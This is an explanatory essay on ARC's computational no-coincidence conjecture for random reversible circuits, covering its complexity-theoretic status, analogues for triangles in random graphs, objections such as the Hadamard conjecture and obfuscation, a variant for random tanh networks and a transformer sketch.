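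Scratch wires cause more trouble in other problems about reversible circuits. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, considers whether two circuits agree on every input, including inputs where the scratch wires start at 1. He needed a more elaborate construction, in which the circuit's unwanted actions cancel out.

Deciding P(C) is also in coNP, because a single hit proves that the property fails. It is therefore coNP-complete.

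### Why 99% and not 100%

Suppose V never made a mistake, meaning that some advice string would make it accept C exactly when P(C) is true. That advice would be a certificate for P(C), so deciding P(C) would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to this one, so all of coNP would lie within NP. The two classes would be equal, because the complement of any problem in NP is in coNP and so would also be in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different.

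Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture self-contradictory, because some random circuits have the property and V must accept them. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response to ARC's post, therefore restricts the second condition to circuits for which P(C) is false. With 99%, the two versions are practically equivalent if P(C) is as rare as the Chebyshev bound suggests.

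Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P(C) has short certificates, and a verifier that checks them satisfies the conjecture. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to prove either statement, so a disproof is probably a long way off. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that very likely works.

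A verifier that only has to reject 99% of random circuits has a much easier task than one that must be perfect. It can accept any circuit that looks unusual in a way that might lead to P(C), without determining whether P(C) is true. Hilton suggests, for example, that it could begin by counting how often each type of gate appears and accept any circuit whose gate proportions are too far from those of a random circuit.

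ARC gives an example where this freedom seems essential. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. For inputs that end in n zeros, the scrambled part receives only 2ⁿ different strings, each of which produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number that do is 1, so the probability that none do is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept this 37% of such circuits. Since nothing seems to distinguish them from the other 63%, V presumably has to accept those as well. This doesn't violate the 99% condition, because circuits of this kind are too rare among random circuits.

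The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary, and *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how one might increase it. When V wrongly accepts a circuit, the advice string and a hit together form a short certificate of the error. A translation can therefore turn each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks property P exactly when V wrongly accepts C. A stricter verifier can require advice for both C and f(C). If C has the property, so does f(C), and advice exists for both. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) lacks the property, and V may still reject f(C).

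If we also assume that V rejects at least half of these translated circuits, each repetition halves the errors, and ten repetitions reduce 1% to about 0.001%. The 99% condition does not guarantee this, because it applies to random circuits and the translated circuits are not random. V might accept all of them. The bound on the advice length also grows quickly with repetition. If each translation squares the size of a circuit, ten repetitions raise the bound to the power of 1,024.

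Reducing V's error rate should be expected to increase its running time. For n = 20, each circuit in ARC's distribution has a probability of at least about 2^(−231,000), so a verifier with a smaller error rate could not wrongly accept any circuit. If V could achieve such small error rates for every n in polynomial time, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP.

### The conjecture as a definition of "unstructured"

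The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some property in coNP holds for 99% of random reversible circuits and implies that P(C) is false. To see why, let Q(C) be the property that no advice string makes V accept C. A single successful advice string refutes Q(C), so Q is in coNP. V accepts every circuit with property P when given suitable advice, so Q(C) implies that P(C) is false.

We can think of Q as a definition of "unstructured". It must be loose enough to include nearly all random circuits but strict enough that every circuit satisfying it has a hit, as the random model predicts. The property "C has a hit" would meet both requirements, but it is in NP and, unless NP = coNP, not in coNP. Q has to guarantee a hit by ruling out every kind of structure that could prevent one, without relying on a specific hit as evidence.

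### What the conjecture does not claim

The conjecture is only that suitable advice exists, which doesn't guarantee that anyone could find or understand it. ARC expects the advice's length to be roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. For n = 20, that could be about 29 kilobytes of text written for an algorithm.

If NP = coNP, the advice could be a certificate that doesn't explain why the circuit has no hits. ARC concedes that its statement of the conjecture is weaker than the idea behind it, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

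The conjecture covers only one kind of coincidence, and Wu describes it as a weak form of what ARC hopes is true of trained networks. V accepts or rejects but does not estimate p. A typical circuit has about a million hits, so a circuit with exactly one would be almost as surprising as a circuit with none. Its output probability would be 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of the expected 2⁻²⁰, but the conjecture does not imply that this discrepancy has an explanation.

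## Arguments and small cases for and against the conjecture

Before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered circuits, it proved a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting, triangles in random graphs. Hilton described the result in the online discussion of ARC's conjecture.

### Triangles, polygons and permanents

A random graph can be built from three groups of n vertices by connecting each pair of vertices from different groups with probability 1/√n, independently of all other pairs. For n = 10,000 the probability is 1/100, so the graph has about 3 million of the 300 million possible edges. A triangle has one vertex in each group. There are 10¹² possible triangles, and each appears with probability 10⁻⁶, so the expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000.

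We can call a triangle count an outrageous coincidence if it is too improbable to expect by chance among all the possible graphs, the same standard ARC uses for circuits. There are 2^300,000,000 graphs on these vertices, so if the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, chance should not produce even one graph with more than about 42 million triangles. For general n, the mean is of order n^1.5, and ARC puts its threshold at order n^(1.75+ε) for any ε > 0.

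Graphs above the threshold exist. If we choose 350 vertices in each group and add every possible edge between the groups, we get about 43 million triangles from only 367,500 edges. The normal distribution vastly underestimates the chance of such a graph, much as e^(−2ⁿ) underestimates how often a circuit has property P. According to the principle, every graph above the threshold should have some structure that accounts for its triangles.

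Hilton's proposition is that a verifier can check for such structure in time proportional to the number of edges. For every large enough graph above the threshold, the verifier accepts some advice string. For a random graph, the probability that such a string exists tends to zero as n grows. The time limit matters because a verifier allowed any polynomial running time could count the triangles directly.

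The proof can be very short. If a graph has 42 million triangles, some vertex in the first group belongs to at least 4,200 of them, while a typical vertex in a random graph belongs to about 100. The advice names this vertex. The verifier marks its neighbours, then counts the edges between marked vertices in one pass through the edge list. A random graph almost certainly has no vertex in 1,000 or more triangles, so no advice can make the verifier accept it.

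However, the verifier hardly needs the advice. In a typical graph, it can check every pair of neighbours of every vertex in the first group in about 100 million steps, which is slower than reading 3 million edges but not by much. Random sampling can be far faster. In a random graph, an edge joins the two ends of about 1% of the paths that go from the second group through a vertex of the first group to the third. Suppose a graph has 42 million triangles. If some vertex has more than 200 neighbours in another group, where 100 is normal, the verifier can accept for that reason alone. Otherwise there are at most 400 million such paths, and an edge joins the ends of at least a tenth of them. A few hundred random paths are enough to tell 10% from 1%.

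Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the proposition to polygons and to permanents. In the polygon version, the vertices are split into k groups arranged in a ring, edges join only neighbouring groups, and a polygon visits each group once. Hilton's hint is to write the edges between each pair of neighbouring groups as a matrix of 0s and 1s. The number of polygons is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of these matrices.

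This suggests a verifier that first subtracts the average density 1/√n from every matrix entry. If the graph is random, each resulting matrix stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 2n^¼. If the graph has far too many polygons, at least one of the matrices must stretch some vector by more than that. The advice can be this vector, and the verifier can confirm the stretch with one matrix-vector multiplication.

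ARC concluded that neither polygons nor permanents were rich enough to produce an interesting principle, even though the permanent is #P-hard to compute exactly. In the triangle and polygon cases, a single kind of structure explains every coincidence, whereas a circuit can have no hits for a very wide range of mathematical reasons. The verifier also has more to establish for circuits, because P(C) is a statement about all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs and no list of examples is enough, while "this graph has many triangles" is a lower bound on a count that a short list of examples can support. The solved cases therefore show that the principle can hold in a precise form, but they do not test the part of the conjecture that is in doubt.

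### Small reversible circuits

A reader asked ARC why a circuit drawn at random from all those with property P should have a short explanation. ARC replied that it had tried this with small circuits, and that in each case the structure that prevented hits was obvious from looking at the circuit. ARC did not say how large the circuits were or how many it tried.

For n = 1, a circuit is a single gate on three wires. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 have no hits, and all 576 always flip the last bit, so this obvious structure is the only way to have no hits. For larger n, the table compares the probability that a circuit has no hits by luck, as a random permutation might, with the probability that it has none because one of the last n wires always flips. The second probability depends on the number of layers, which is n in the reader's question and n² in ARC's conjecture.

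| n | Wires | No hits in a random permutation | A final wire always flips (n layers) | A final wire always flips (n² layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 in 217 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 3 | 9 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 12 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 | 24 | 1 in 10¹¹² | 1 in 6 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 10⁹⁸ |

The comparison is rough, because shallow circuits do not behave much like random permutations. With n layers, examples with the obvious structure become more common than lucky ones at n = 4. With n² layers, this happens only at n = 8, where examples are too rare to find by generating random circuits. So in small, shallow circuits, we should expect to see obvious structure whether or not the conjecture is true. In small circuits of the depth the conjecture specifies, most examples should be lucky ones.

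A random sample also shows only the most common kind of structure, but the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. Circuits that check an unsatisfiable formula, like those in the proof that deciding P(C) is coNP-hard, would almost never appear in such a sample, and a counterexample would probably be at least as rare.

Vaintrob's *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025) mentions tests by David Matolcsi, then a researcher at ARC, who sampled many circuits by brute force. He found that simple surprising properties, such as a bias towards outputting 1s, tended to have explanations, such as an excess of "or" gates in the last layer. These results are encouraging, but a bias in the outputs is much easier to detect and explain than a complete absence of hits.

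### Demanding fewer errors

The conjecture allows V to wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture implied a version with a much smaller error rate, and that version seemed implausible, we would have reason to doubt the original. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* explores this approach by repeatedly translating the circuits that V wrongly accepts into new circuits and testing them again.

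The argument needs an extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity. It says that there is a fixed fraction δ > 0 such that, in every round, some polynomial-time translation lets the verifier catch at least a fraction δ of its remaining errors. After m rounds the error rate is at most

0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ.

With δ = 0.1, reducing it from 1% to one in a million takes 88 rounds. If each translation squares a circuit's size, the exponent in the verifier's running time grows by a factor of 2⁸⁸, so the running time is still polynomial but impractical.

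The assumption could fail if the translated circuits keep whatever feature caused V to err. De Bona considers the assumption reasonable because a translation can go through an intermediate problem, such as satisfiability of a formula, which would probably remove that feature. Hilton replied that he did not see why the assumption should be true.

De Bona leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false. If the rounds could go on forever without needing more resources, the error rate would fall to zero and NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. This conclusion doesn't follow because the resources needed keep growing, and De Bona admits that it is unclear how much the amplified version should lower confidence in the conjecture. Hilton found the amplified version plausible. Eric Neyman had already suggested that the error rate could be exponentially small in n. For n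 = 20 that might mean one in a million, far above the 2^(−231,000) that would rule out errors altogether.

An earlier draft of De Bona's argument used a stronger assumption, under which the resources the verifier needs would grow much more slowly. Neyman pointed out that this assumption would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size and one could run enough rounds to eliminate every error. He thought it unlikely that anyone could prove this equivalence so easily. If he is right, the weak point is the stronger assumption rather than the conjecture.

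### Expert opinion and the Hadamard conjecture

Neyman, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, reports from conversations with a few professors that many researchers in the field think the conjecture is false. Their scepticism deserves some weight, because they know how often attempts to find short certificates for coNP problems have failed. But those attempts sought certificates that are never wrong, and researchers have much less experience with verifiers that may err on 1% of random instances.

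Some people who worked at ARC have doubts too. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written after he left, calls the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their places, such as the grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

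Hadamard matrices exist for every size that is a multiple of 4 up to several hundred, but a heuristic estimate of how many have size 100 is close to zero. There are 2^10,000 grids of this size, each with 4,950 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their places about 8% of the time. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices is about 2^(−8,000). Accounting for whether each row has an even or odd number of −1s raises this to about 2^(−3,200).

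Algebraic constructions explain why Hadamard matrices exist at the known sizes. For example, four copies of a Hadamard matrix, one with its signs reversed, form another of twice the size. No known explanation covers all multiples of 4. Matolcsi concludes that ARC must believe either that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, and he considers this an awkward foundation for a research agenda. The example counts against the informal principle more than against the conjecture about circuits, which does not require explanations to be simple. The Hadamard conjecture may also just be an open problem, as Chebyshev's bias was before anyone had explained it.

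### Truths without short proofs

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He also found that some provable statements have proofs enormously longer than the statements, which is known as speed-up. The critic who cited Skewes's number had this in mind. When ARC answered that a reason need not be a proof, the critic replied that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have the same limitation. Vaintrob now finds ARC's approach more promising than he once did, but he also expects any sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" to be false or unprovable.

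The critic's objection holds against a system that must judge every statement correctly, but V has an easier task. Suppose a circuit reads the first 2n bits of its input as a text and has a hit exactly when the text is a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, the circuit has no hits for any n, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove this for all n at once. V can accept all circuits that visibly consist of a proof checker connected in this way, without settling whether they have hits, because such circuits are extremely rare among random ones.

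The same reply works for unsatisfiable formulas. In a formula with 100 variables and 600 random clauses of three variables each, a random assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)⁶⁰⁰. The expected number of solutions is therefore about 1/50,000, so nearly every such formula is unsatisfiable. But a typical one seems to have no short proof of unsatisfiability. In resolution, the proof system behind most SAT solvers, the shortest proofs typically grow exponentially with the number of variables. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no fast algorithm can certify most such formulas as unsatisfiable without ever making a mistake.

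It is no coincidence that a random formula with this many clauses has no solutions, so the principle does not require a reason for it. The circuit that checks the formula has the property P, however, so V must accept it. V can do so by recognizing the circuit as a formula checker, whether or not the formula has a solution. Wu notes that the two conjectures are similar and differ mainly in the advice string.

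These replies protect the conjecture but somewhat weaken its meaning. In both examples V accepts a circuit without evidence that the axioms are consistent or that the formula is unsatisfiable. V detects the kind of structure that makes it possible for a circuit to have no hits, but this does not show why the circuit has none.

### Circuits with hidden structure

Cryptography offers a way to hide structure from V. One can take a circuit whose last wire always flips, so that it obviously has the property, and apply *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible. The rewritten circuit no longer contains the flipped wire but still has no hits.

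Wu uses this example to argue that V needs advice, because without it V would have to recognize obfuscated circuits unaided. The advice string can contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which together act as a secret key. V repeats the obfuscation and checks that it gets the same result. A match shows that the two circuits compute the same function, and V can then detect the flipped wire in the original. Finding this advice may be infeasible for anyone who did not build the circuit, but the conjecture requires only that it exists.

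This reply extends to any circuit that a short recipe can produce. Let the advice be a program that prints the circuit within a fixed time limit, and let V accept if the program is at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's most compact standard description. Fewer than 1% of random circuits have such a program, because there are too few short programs. So a counterexample would have to be a circuit with property P that no short, fast program can print. This excludes most of the examples people think of, since they usually start from a recipe.

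Every circuit with the property has a short description if we ignore running time. By the Chebyshev bound, at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ has the property, so giving a circuit's position in a list of those that do takes about n fewer bits than describing it directly. For n = 20 this saves 20 bits, more than the eight that V requires. But recovering the circuit from its position means working through an extremely long list. Whether the conjecture is true therefore depends on whether V can efficiently check some substitute for this description, which is slow to decode.

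Some circuits compute the same function as a simpler circuit with a flipped wire, even though no efficient process leads from one to the other. If NP and coNP are different, there is no general, efficient way to certify that two circuits are equivalent, so V might be unable to connect such a circuit to the simpler one.

### Could a circuit just be lucky?

From n = 17 on, luck is very unlikely to produce even one circuit with the property, which answers another objection, that one of infinitely many circuits should eventually have it by chance. As n grows, the probability that a given circuit has the property falls much faster than the number of circuits grows. If every circuit behaved like its own random permutation, the expected number of circuits with the property, for all n from 17 upwards combined, would be less than 2^(−50,000). For n up to 16, lucky circuits may well exist, but V can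 test all the relevant inputs, as with n = 10.

The same calculation is also a reply to the objection, based on Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that most facts about simple programs are true for no reason. Those facts are typically unsurprising, whereas a lack of hits is so improbable that it should never happen without a reason.

A stronger objection combines luck with structure. The calculation applies to circuits with no structure, and a little structure can make luck far more likely. One example is the circuits that leave their first n bits unchanged, which V presumably has to accept as a group. For the conjecture to hold, V must recognize every type of structure that makes luck a realistic possibility, and all these types together must cover no more than 1% of random circuits. Nobody has a list of the types, so neither condition is easy to check.

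### Why a proof is unlikely soon

A disproof of the conjecture would also have to show that NP and coNP are different. The most natural kind of disproof would exhibit an infinite family of circuits and show that they have the property but that no suitable advice exists. This would require a proof that every circuit in the family has the property. A reader of ARC's post observed that this proof has a fixed length, so it could itself serve as the advice, with minor changes for each circuit. Neyman agreed but pointed out that a nonconstructive disproof could show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

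A proof of the conjecture may be even less likely. Unless NP = coNP, such a proof would have to rule out lucky circuits for every n, so ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory.

No proof, disproof or revised statement seems to have appeared by October 2026. Progress is more likely to come from someone proposing a specific verifier that others can try to break. They could do so by finding a circuit that has the property but for which no advice works, or by finding advice that makes the verifier accept more than 1% of random circuits. A verifier that survived many such attempts would be good evidence for the conjecture, much as the known digits of π are evidence that π is normal.

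## A version of the conjecture for random neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) stated its conjecture for reversible circuits, but it wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, Dunbar and Aaronson looked for neural networks with random weights that could replace the circuits in the conjecture.

The replacement works only if random networks behave like random functions, because a property counts as a coincidence only when it is unlikely to arise by chance. For example, the property might be that no input makes all n outputs of a network negative. If a random network gives almost the same outputs for every input, its outputs have effectively one sign pattern, which is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Nearly every such network then has the property, so the property needs no explanation. Deep random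 circuits made of ordinary gates have the same problem, since they usually compute constants.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) has the discouraging subtitle "Random Networks are not Random Functions". Whether this is true turns out to depend on the *activation function* σ, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Two common choices are ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when σ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a Gaussian:

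E[σ(z)] = 0, for z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Tanh meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU is never negative and has a mean of about 0.40, so it fails.

### From one layer to the next

In their setting, every layer has n units, the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0, and there are no biases. Each input vector has length √n. The variance of the weights is set so that every unit's weighted sum has variance 1. For ReLU, this amounts to Kaiming initialization, a standard way to choose the starting weights for training.

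In a wide network, the weighted sums z₁ and z₂ that two different inputs produce in the same unit are close to jointly normal. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation k describes the relationship completely. The correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²].

Repeating this map once per layer gives the correlation at the output.

To find where the repetition leads, Dunbar and Aaronson write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. If two standard normal variables have correlation k, the average of Heᵢ(z₁)Heⱼ(z₂) is j! kʲ when i = j and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms therefore vanish. If aⱼ is the coefficient of Heⱼ in σ, then

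C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²].

For example, the activation z² is 1 + He₂, and its mean square is 3, so C(k) = (1 + 2k²)/3. Two uncorrelated inputs have correlation 1/3 after one layer and about 0.41 after two, and their correlation converges to ½, a fixed point of C. Subtracting 1 from the activation leaves only He₂ and gives C(k) = k². A correlation of ½ then falls to ¼ after one layer and 1/16 after two, and rapidly approaches 0.

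The general proof follows the same pattern. Since a₀ is the mean of σ, C(0) is 0 exactly when the mean is 0. C(1) is always 1, because identical inputs give identical outputs. No coefficient in the series is negative, so the graph of C curves upwards between 0 and 1 unless σ is a straight line. If the mean is 0, this curve starts at 0 and ends at 1, so it lies below the diagonal in between and every layer reduces a positive correlation. Negative correlations also move towards 0. If the mean is not 0, C(0) is positive and the correlation cannot tend to 0.

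The condition that σ be nonlinear excludes σ(z) = z, for which C(k) = k and the correlation never changes.

### ReLU and tanh

For ReLU, the map has the closed form

C(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)] / π.

This sends 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. Further layers raise the correlation to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68, and it keeps climbing towards 1.

For tanh, the series contains only odd powers of k and begins 0.930k + 0.056k³. Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated, and each layer multiplies a small correlation by about 0.93. The table shows how the correlation between two inputs changes if it starts at 0.5.

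| Layers | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The difference comes from ReLU's nonzero mean, not its kink. With the mean subtracted, giving max(0, z) − 0.40, correlations shrink toward zero by a factor of about 0.73 per layer, faster than with tanh.

Inputs that are almost identical take more layers to separate. Two strings of n values ±1 that differ in one place have correlation 1 − 2/n. With tanh, the gap between their correlation and 1 grows by about 18% per layer at first, so for n = 1,000 the gap takes roughly 40 layers to become substantial. The number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of n.

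### Limits of the theorem

The theorem relies on an approximation that expands the distribution of a network's outputs in powers of 1/n, taken from a 2022 textbook by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin. Dunbar and Aaronson drop the terms of order 1/n² and smaller, and do not bound the resulting error. The expansion applies to a fixed set of inputs, whereas a conjecture like ARC's concerns exponentially many inputs.

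Extra depth cannot remove all dependence between outputs. The correlation k falls exponentially with depth, but terms of order 1/n remain, and these may grow with depth. In a footnote, Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that the width most likely has to grow exponentially with the depth to keep these terms small. If the depth is proportional to log n, k shrinks only as an inverse power of n. Polynomial width therefore gives polynomially small dependence, and making the dependence exponentially small may require exponential width. By contrast, Gay and colleagues proved exponentially small dependence for random reversible circuits of polynomial size.

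### The conjecture for networks

The October 2025 version of Dunbar and Aaronson's work includes a formal conjecture about tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n units in each hidden layer, Gaussian random weights and depth proportional to log n. The property P(C) holds if no input of n ±1 values makes all n outputs of the network C negative. Like ARC's conjecture, this one proposes that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that accepts every network with this property when given suitable advice, while for 99% of random networks no advice makes V accept.

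They take no position on whether it is true, but offer it as the correct analogue of ARC's conjecture.

As stated, the conjecture has a problem that a short calculation reveals, though they do not give one. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of inputs that do so is 1. If the outputs for different inputs are independent, the probability that there are none is

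(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

The property is therefore not rare. V would have to accept about 37% of random networks, but under the conjecture it can accept at most 1%. If random tanh networks behave like random functions, as the theorem is meant to show, the conjecture is false for a reason unrelated to explanations. No correction seems to have appeared.

The problem remains without the independence assumption. Reversing the sign of every weight into one output unit gives an equally likely network and reverses the sign of that unit's output for every input. All 2ⁿ patterns of positive and negative outputs are therefore equally likely to be missing from a random network's outputs, so the probability of P(C) is exactly the average fraction of patterns that no input produces. This could be below 1% only if nearly every input produced a different pattern, as in a reversible circuit. A random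 function from 20 bits to 20 bits misses about 386,000 of the 1,048,576 patterns. If similar inputs tend to share a pattern, the network misses even more.

Special features of an architecture can also affect such a property. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post noted that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends all zeros to all zeros. Such a circuit always has a hit, so P would never be true and ARC's conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits. In a tanh network without biases, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every output. The conjecture includes pairs of opposite inputs, which the theorem excludes, but this symmetry is harmless here. Each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ opposite pairs produces an all-negative output with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, and the chance that none does is still about 1/e.

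Applying the 99% condition only to networks without the property would remove the contradiction. But V would still have to accept every network that has the property by chance and reject nearly all the others, even though chance may be the only difference between them.

### A possible repair

A better repair is to require only the first n/2 outputs to be negative. An input now meets the requirement with probability 2^(−n/2), so the expected number that do is 2^(n/2). If the outputs are independent, the probability that there are none is about

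e^(−2^(n/2)).

For n = 40, about a million inputs should meet the requirement, and the chance that none does is about e^(−1,000,000). But V is unlikely to find one by testing a few inputs at random, because only one in a million qualifies.

The counting test for an outrageous coincidence depends on the precision of the weights, which the conjecture doesn't specify. With 32 bits per weight, a network with n = 50 and 100 layers takes about 8 million bits to describe. The improbability of the repaired property is about 48 million bits, which is larger, so the property passes the test. At n = 40, the property fails because its improbability is only 1.5 million bits, while the network takes 5.1 million bits to describe.

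The repaired property resembles the one in ARC's second attempt at a conjecture. The flaw that led ARC to abandon that version would not arise for wide tanh networks, because they do not tend to compute constant functions.

The repair may also need wider hidden layers. In a network of width n, the correlation between two unrelated inputs averages 0 but varies between random networks. A rough calculation for deep tanh networks gives a typical size of 2.7/√n, or 0.27 for n = 100. A correlation of 0.27 hardly matters for a single output, but it makes it about 3,000 times as likely as with no correlation that both inputs make the same 50 outputs negative. With hidden layers of a million units, the typical correlation is 0.0027 and the factor is only about 1.09. The hidden layers should have many more than n² units, which can still be polynomial in n.

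### What random networks can tell us about trained ones

Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if a no-coincidence conjecture of this kind is true and V exists, this is evidence that rare behaviours produce detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If the conjecture is false, they take this as evidence that obfuscated circuits can arise naturally and that we should expect them inside AI models.

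Both inferences are weaker for trained networks than they may seem. V must accept every network with the property, including trained ones, but the limit on how often it wrongly accepts a network applies only to random networks. Training usually changes weights in ways that are easy to detect. For example, it can make a weight matrix stretch a few directions much more than a random matrix would. V could use such signs to accept every network that looks trained, whether or not it has the property. It would then satisfy the conjecture without helping a tester find out whether a particular trained model ever gives a certain output.

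If the repaired conjecture is false, for every candidate V, either some network has the property but no advice that V accepts, or V accepts too many random networks. But training might never produce a network that lacks an explanation. To conclude that real models contain obfuscated structure, we would also need evidence about which networks training produces.

Training nevertheless starts from a random network, so such a network is a natural standard for what counts as surprising. Researchers can also compare an estimate deduced from a random network's weights with the true answer, as they have done in recent work on wide random networks.

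### A sketch for transformers

The more practical surprise that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has in mind is that a trained language model predicts text far better than a random network. A commenter on ARC's post argued that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, and sketched a version about prediction. In this version, a computable process generates random text that has much lower entropy than uniformly random text, so it is much more predictable. A transformer T has property P(T) if its average loss is low when it predicts this text, where the loss penalizes giving the correct next token a low probability. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that accepts some polynomial-length advice for every T with this property, but accepts no advice for 99% of transformers.

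The commenter pointed out that V cannot ignore the advice and just test T on a few inputs. T can have a low average loss but a high loss on those inputs, so V might reject a transformer that has the property.

However, the advice can avoid this difficulty by being a single text that T predicts well. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "low" means an average loss below 3 per token. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If T has an average loss below 3, at least one text has a loss below 3, and V can run T on that text to check. If the scores a random transformer gives to possible next tokens behave like independent standard normal variables, even the text it predicts best has a loss of about 6.7, so it has no text with a loss below 3. Under this assumption, the sketched conjecture is true, but one well-predicted text does not explain why T is good at prediction.

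The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a much richer kind of explanation. When a reader asked how an explanation could account for everything a network memorizes, ARC replied that its best guess is a model of the distribution of the network's activations. This model would contain learned regularities, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

A more demanding conjecture would use a property that no short list of examples can establish, such as a transformer never giving a certain token a high probability on any input. It would also need a baseline for random transformers like the one that Dunbar and Aaronson propose for simpler networks. Choosing the baseline takes care, because the wrong initial weights can cause rank collapse, in which self-attention gives all tokens similar representations (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025). A transformer in this state would be a poor stand-in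 for a random function, for much the same reason that a deep ReLU network is.

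## Algorithms and experiments on random instances

The hardness theorems concern worst-case networks. Random networks might be much easier, and ARC has spent 2025 and 2026 developing estimators for random instances of several problems. But random instances are not always easier than the worst case, and the permanent is the standard counterexample.

### Lipton's theorem

Richard Lipton proved in 1991 that computing permanents exactly is as hard for random matrices as for all matrices, if the entries are whole numbers modulo a large enough prime. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, we choose a random matrix B and consider A + tB for different numbers t. Its permanent is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. For any nonzero t, A + tB is a uniformly random matrix, because adding a uniformly random number modulo a prime to a fixed number gives a uniformly random result. An algorithm that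 works on random matrices can therefore compute the polynomial at t = 1, 2, …, n + 1, and these values determine its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and work modulo 7. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial f(t) of degree 2, and its values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 2 and 1. Any polynomial of degree 2 satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), so the permanent of A is 15 − 6 + 1 = 10, or 3 modulo 7. Calculating it directly also gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

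The procedure still works if the algorithm fails on a small fraction of random matrices. For n = 20 we need 21 values, so if the algorithm fails on fewer than 1 in 63 matrices, all 21 values are correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure with new choices of B makes errors rare. If the prime is larger than n!, the result also gives the ordinary permanent of any matrix of 0s and 1s, which is #P-hard to compute.

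Lipton's argument depends on exact values. For n = 20, the formula for f(0) multiplies one of the values by 352,716, so with ordinary numbers a small relative error could make the answer badly wrong. The theorem therefore leaves open whether good estimates are possible on random instances.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center sets a standard for such estimates. The matching sampling principle concerns a network M with parameters θ and two random inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G such that every θ has an advice string π, at most about as long as θ, with which G satisfies

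E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

for every ε > 0. The right-hand side is the mean squared error of an average over 1/ε² sampled values of x. G may take about as long as those 1/ε² runs, up to a constant factor, and it must be mechanistic.

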